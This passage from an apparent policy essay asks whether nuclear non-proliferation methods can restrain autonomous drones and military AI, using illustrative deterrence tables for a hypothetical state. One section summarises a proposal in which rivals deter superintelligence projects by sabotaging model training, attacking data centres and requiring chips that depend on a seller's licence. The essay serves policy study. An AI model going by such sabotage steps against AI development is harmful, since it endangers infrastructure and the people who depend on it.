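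That comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention while it was building a huge secret biological weapons programme. A purely voluntary promise does little to restrain a government that wants to break it. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, and according to an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, only Russia has shown a willingness to deploy fully autonomous nuclear-armed systems. North Korea announced in 2022 that if an attack endangered its command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", though this could mean officers following standing orders rather than a machine launching the strike. China and the United States share an interest in talking Russia and North Korea out of such systems, but Moscow and Pyongyang have built their nuclear forces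 partly out of fear of an American first strike.

### Why protection does not replace a drone

Allies could do without the bomb because a guarantee could also deter an invasion, which is the bomb's main purpose. Drones have many uses besides deterring invasion. In the example of Velia, the small state that Harrow protects, a bomb costs 4 and is worth less the more Velia trusts Harrow's promise. The table adds a fleet of autonomous drones, which costs 1.

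| Harrow's guarantee | Value of a bomb (cost 4) | Value of the drones (cost 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9 |
| Half believed | 6 | 7.5 |
| Fully believed | 2 | 6 |

If the values fall steadily, Velia gives up the bomb once it is about 75 percent confident in the guarantee. It keeps the drones however confident it is, because even a perfectly reliable ally takes days or weeks to arrive, and until then Velia has to watch its border, stop raids and hold its ground.

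Ukraine is now fighting without a security guarantee, and the one it is negotiating would apply to a future attack. Even with that guarantee, Ukraine would want drones to hold the front line until foreign troops arrived, if any did. Its supporters also want it to have drones. In 2025 the Pentagon paid for about 33,000 small computers that keep Ukrainian drones on target despite jamming. A person still picks the target, but the same kind of hardware could run software that picks targets itself.

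The United States has treated nuclear weapons and drones differently in Taiwan. American officials made Taiwan stop its nuclear work in the 1970s and again in 1988. In June 2024 the United States approved the sale of about 1,000 attack drones to the island. American commanders also plan to fill the Taiwan Strait with uncrewed boats and aircraft to slow an invasion while other forces get ready. A Taiwanese bomb could have started a war that Washington did not want, whereas Taiwan's drones would give Washington more time to decide whether to fight and leave less of the fighting to Americans if it did.

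The fear of being dragged into a war does give a protector one reason to restrain an ally's drones. Scharre worries about autonomous boats and aircraft from rival countries meeting in disputed waters, where neither side may know whether an attack was deliberate. He doubts that such an incident would start a full-scale war unless a leader was looking for an excuse. The Modern War Institute raises a more dangerous case, in which better AI for tracking missile launchers might tempt South Korea to strike North Korea early. South Korea already plans to hit the North's forces with conventional weapons in a crisis.

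The United States could use its influence over such allies to ask for narrower promises, such as keeping autonomous weapons away from a disputed border in peacetime or never letting them attack nuclear forces. It asked Israel and Pakistan for similarly limited promises after failing to stop them from building nuclear weapons. Both kept their weapons untested for years, partly because a test would have been obvious. An ally's promise about its drones' software would be harder to check.

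### Threats against cheating that nobody sees

A government gives in to a threat if (*p* − *q*) × *S* > *V*, where *p* is its chance of being punished if it defies the threat, *q* is its chance of being punished if it complies, *S* is the harm from the punishment, and *V* is the weapon's value after costs. Even with a perfect guarantee, Velia's drones have a *V* of 5. Suppose other governments punish nine out of ten violations that they see.

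| What Velia is building | Chance others see it | *p* | *q* | *S* | (*p* − *q*) × *S* | *V* | Velia's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bomb | 80% | 72% | 10% | 10 | 6.2 | 4 | Stops |
| Autonomous drones | 20% | 18% | 10% | 10 | 0.8 | 5 | Continues |
| Autonomous drones, with a harsher threat | 20% | 18% | 10% | 50 | 4 | 5 | Continues |
| The same, with more false accusations | 20% | 18% | 15% | 50 | 1.5 | 5 | Continues |

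Velia keeps its drones even when the punishment is five times as harsh. The threat would work only if the harm exceeded 62, and few governments would believe that a rival would inflict that much harm over a change of software. The last row, where the harm would have to exceed 166, may be the most realistic. If outsiders cannot tell which drones are autonomous, they will sometimes punish a country that has complied. Iraq had a similar problem in the 1990s, when it had destroyed most of its weapons but could not prove it.

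Threats are also harder to make in time against autonomous weapons than against nuclear weapons. A state must spend money on a bomb programme for years before it produces anything, so a threat can arrive while the state still has no weapon to give up. An army gets some benefit from an autonomous drone as soon as it installs the software, and in a war it would lose that benefit every day it complied with a demand to stop using it.

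The American sanctions laws of the 1970s worked, if Miller is right, because governments knew in advance that certain imports or a nuclear test would bring penalties. Congress could pass a similar law on autonomous weapons, but Israel, Turkey and Ukraine would be among the first countries it hit, and presidents would probably waive it for them, as they did for Pakistan. Attacking the factories that make such weapons is also less promising than bombing a reactor. Ukraine has repeatedly attacked Russia's main drone factory, at Yelabuga, since April 2024, but Russia has still increased production.

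### Threatening data centres instead

Hendrycks and his co-authors propose a threat against a target that is easier to find: a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at almost every mental task. They expect that if one country came close to succeeding, its rivals would sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Rivals would start by spying, then secretly interfere with the model's training so that it performed poorly. If that failed, they could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's power or cooling and, as a last resort, fire missiles at it. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that this threat already exists and that governments only need to recognise it.

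A large data centre, like an enrichment plant, is visible, expensive and slow to replace. They estimate that building one underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. They also recognise that the threat must come with a promise, which Pauly calls coercive assurance. A government must believe that its ordinary data centres will be safe if it does not pursue superintelligence, so they want inspections that can distinguish those data centres from ones used to develop it.

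*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that the milder forms of sabotage might stop working if AI projects became well protected against hackers and spies. Rivals could then only threaten missile strikes, and a strike on a nuclear-armed state's data centre could lead to nuclear war. The Modern War Institute points to the difficulty of detection. In 1949 American and British weather planes carrying paper filters picked up radioactive dust from the first Soviet nuclear test, and some officials in Washington still refused to believe it had happened. No comparable method exists for detecting superintelligence, so a rival might attack too early or fail to attack in time. Bas and Coe's model of preventive war predicts the same kind of mistake when information is poor.

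Even if the threat worked, it would do little about drones, because their software needs no giant data centre that a rival could sabotage.

### A deal on the Iranian model

The 2015 nuclear agreement gave Iran relief from sanctions in return for limits that inspectors could measure. In theory, an agreement on drones could copy most of its features.

| Iran deal | Nearest equivalent for drones | Main difficulty |
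|---|---|---|
| A limit on working centrifuges | A limit on large armed drones | Small drones are easy to hide |
| Enrichment of no more than 3.67 percent | A human command before every attack | New software can remove the requirement |
| Monitoring of ore and centrifuge rotors | Monitoring of jet engines and advanced chips | Small drones need neither |
| Sending used fuel abroad | The seller keeps control of the software | The buyer may write its own |
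| Relief from sanctions | Access to aircraft, chips and parts | Nobody can easily take them back |
| Snapback | Ending licences and software updates | It works only on products that need them |

The limits on Iran extended its breakout time from a few months to a year, but a limit on the size of a drone fleet would not give other countries more time to respond. Suppose Velia has 2,000 remotely piloted drones and 100 technicians, each of whom needs ten minutes to load new software onto a drone. They could convert the whole fleet in three hours and 20 minutes. If a deal with Harrow cut the fleet to 1,000, it would be less dangerous, but the technicians could convert it in half the time.

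Several governments would have to provide the other side of the exchange. The United States could offer aircraft, chips and the lifting of sanctions, while China could offer the motors, cameras and batteries that most drone makers buy from it. If only one of them withheld its goods, the target could turn to the other. Russia and China helped get Iran to negotiate by supporting UN sanctions, but have since refused to enforce them.

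A deal of this kind would be easier with a friendly customer that wants an expensive aircraft. Kallenborn suggests that American designers build the AI so deeply into an aircraft that a buyer or thief cannot remove it and use it elsewhere. The seller could also make the aircraft depend on regular updates, much as the Soviet Union supplied reactor fuel and took it back after use. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose AI chips that stop working unless the seller regularly renews a digital licence, which would be a form of snapback that needs no Security Council vote.

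Buyers would have good reason to distrust a switch that lets the seller disable a weapon over a broken promise, because the seller could also use it in a trade dispute. The more reliable the switch is, the harder it is for the seller to promise credibly not to misuse it. In 2025 several European politicians worried publicly that the United States could disable the F-35 fighters it had sold them. A country that expects to fight for its life would probably prefer a worse drone that it fully controls.

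### Bans that no great power enforced

Governments have given up some weapons without a superpower forcing them to. Scharre and Lamberth studied attempts to limit weapons from ancient India to the present and conclude that success depends on whether states want the limit and whether it is practical. How much states want it depends on how horrible they think the weapon is compared with how useful it is. A limit is practical if it is clear, armies can obey it in combat, states can see whether others obey it, and only a few countries need to agree to it. Whether it is legally binding seems to make almost no difference.

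The campaign against landmines is the usual model for a treaty on autonomous weapons. A mine is a crude autonomous weapon, since it goes off without anyone choosing the victim. The CCW restricted mines in 1980 but did not ban them, and by the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million in the ground in 68 countries. When the CCW's members met in 1995, only 14 supported a ban. Campaigners and a few governments then moved the talks outside the CCW, and in 1997, 122 countries signed a treaty in Ottawa banning mines. Its members have since got rid of more than 53 million.

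About 100 governments wanted to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons at the CCW in November 2026, far more than the 14 that backed a mine ban in 1995. A treaty outside the CCW would therefore have enough supporters, but it might not restrain the armies that matter. The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine ban, though it influenced American policy for some years. In 2014 the United States promised not to use anti-personnel mines outside Korea, but in 2024 it sent some to Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the ban. Many countries had given up mines when they did not expect to need them, whereas front-line states already know that they need drones.

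The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions is an awkward precedent for another reason. These weapons scatter small bombs over a wide area, and those that fail to explode go on killing civilians for years. The treaty bans cluster munitions, but its definition excludes some weapons with fewer than ten small bombs if, among other conditions, each bomb can "detect and engage a single target object". The negotiators treated a bomb's ability to find its own target as a safety feature. This is close to the American argument that automated aiming could save civilians. Governments that own such weapons would defend them in negotiations over any new treaty.

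The ban on chemical weapons has gone further. By 2023, its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles under international inspection. Baker counts only one other major non-nuclear agreement since 1945 that required verification, the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which is no longer in force. The chemical ban also needed help from the great powers. Syria joined it in 2013 because the United States had threatened air strikes and Russia had brokered a deal to avoid them. Syria's government still kept some of its chemical weapons and used them again.

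Hendrycks and colleagues think that states will break any AI treaty that isn't backed by a threat of force, because armies want the abilities the treaty would forbid. History gives them some support, since the voluntary limits that lasted mostly covered weapons that armies could do without, such as lasers that permanently blind people. Even the ban on those lasers allows ones that dazzle people temporarily. Autonomous drones are more useful than such weapons, but a narrow rule might leave armies most of what they want. The Red Cross, for example, wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which would still allow some that attack tanks or radars.

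Such a rule is simple, as Scharre and Lamberth recommend, and much clearer than a requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment". They also advise basing rules for new weapons on their purpose, because technical details soon go out of date. But an army can train a drone that recognises trucks to recognise soldiers too, so it could follow the rule for years and then abandon it within days.

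Matthijs Maas was more hopeful in a 2019 article on the lessons of nuclear weapons for military AI. He argued that norms can slow the spread of a weapon once institutions support them, and that organised groups of experts can get arms control started. Experts have done much of the work on autonomous weapons at the CCW, but they have had less effect on what the United States and Russia will accept. A norm might still affect governments that care about their reputation and have no urgent need for the weapons, as the mine ban did before the invasion of Ukraine.

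### Restraint between enemies

Armies sometimes hold back a weapon during a war because they fear the enemy will use it on them. In the First World War, the two sides fired 66 million gas shells. Gas killed about 90,000 people, less than one percent of the war's dead, and did little to decide who won. In the Second World War, the main powers had large stocks of gas but hardly used it against anyone who could retaliate with gas. Japan did use it against China, which had none.

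Restraint in bombing cities did not last. Hitler at first held back from bombing British cities for fear of retaliation. Then one night German aircraft hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in response, and both sides soon stopped holding back. Scharre and Lamberth think that a rule that banned bombing only some targets was too hard to follow, since factories and railway stations were in the middle of cities. A rule against gas was simpler, and gas was also less useful.

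Autonomous weapons could fail in the way the bombers did. Maas argues that many uses of military AI will always be prone to "normal accidents", failures that arise when the parts of a complicated system interact unexpectedly. He therefore considers promises of "meaningful human control" largely inadequate. Suppose two armies agree not to let their drones target people, and each will stop complying after the first apparent violation. If there is a 2 percent chance each week that an error looks like a deliberate attack, the agreement has only a 35 percent chance of lasting a year.

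In peacetime, rules about visible behaviour may do better. Scharre and Lamberth suggest agreeing on how uncrewed ships should act near other vessels and how they should warn before using force. Each side could check compliance by watching the other's ships, whatever software they ran. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement for their crewed warships in 1972, when neither would have let the other inspect its fleet. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend hotlines and regular exchanges for the same purpose. These measures would make an accidental war less likely but would not stop anyone from acquiring the weapons.

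### Whether the nuclear comparison misleads

Critics say the comparison makes AI look easier to control than it is. Fujimoto and Benz repeat three differences that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison described in 2023. Governments built the first nuclear weapons, while private companies lead in AI. Nuclear weapons need large plants, but AI is digital. AI also changes so quickly that a treaty may be out of date before diplomats finish it. The Modern War Institute adds that everyone could see what the bomb did to Hiroshima, whereas a powerful AI might take years to change how armies fight, as electricity took years to change factories. There may therefore be no single moment that frightens governments into acting.

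Fujimoto and Benz still use the comparison. They think the dangers of military AI could become as serious as those of nuclear war, and that no other field has such a long record of verifiable agreements between enemies. They also say that deterrence is a useful place to start because AI researchers already understand its basic ideas. They concede that it may be too early for AI arms control and recommend that governments begin by sharing more information about their military AI.

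This argument supports studying nuclear diplomacy more than it supports copying the NPT. The credibility of a threat or promise depends mostly on governments. A buyer worried about a kill switch in its aircraft has much the same problem as Iran had with American sanctions relief, since both depend on another government keeping its word. But the critics are right that the weapons differ. The NPT relied on a scarce material and on two powers that could control most of the countries able to produce it, and neither condition holds for small drones.

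Scharre and Lamberth think the closest comparison is with the submarines, aircraft and chemical weapons produced by the industrial revolution. Governments could try to limit particular military uses of modern industry, though they could not have agreed to fight without it altogether. The leading military powers met to discuss arms control in 17 different years between 1874 and 1938. They mostly kept gas off the battlefields of the Second World War, but failed to restrain the bombers and submarines that their armed forces valued more.
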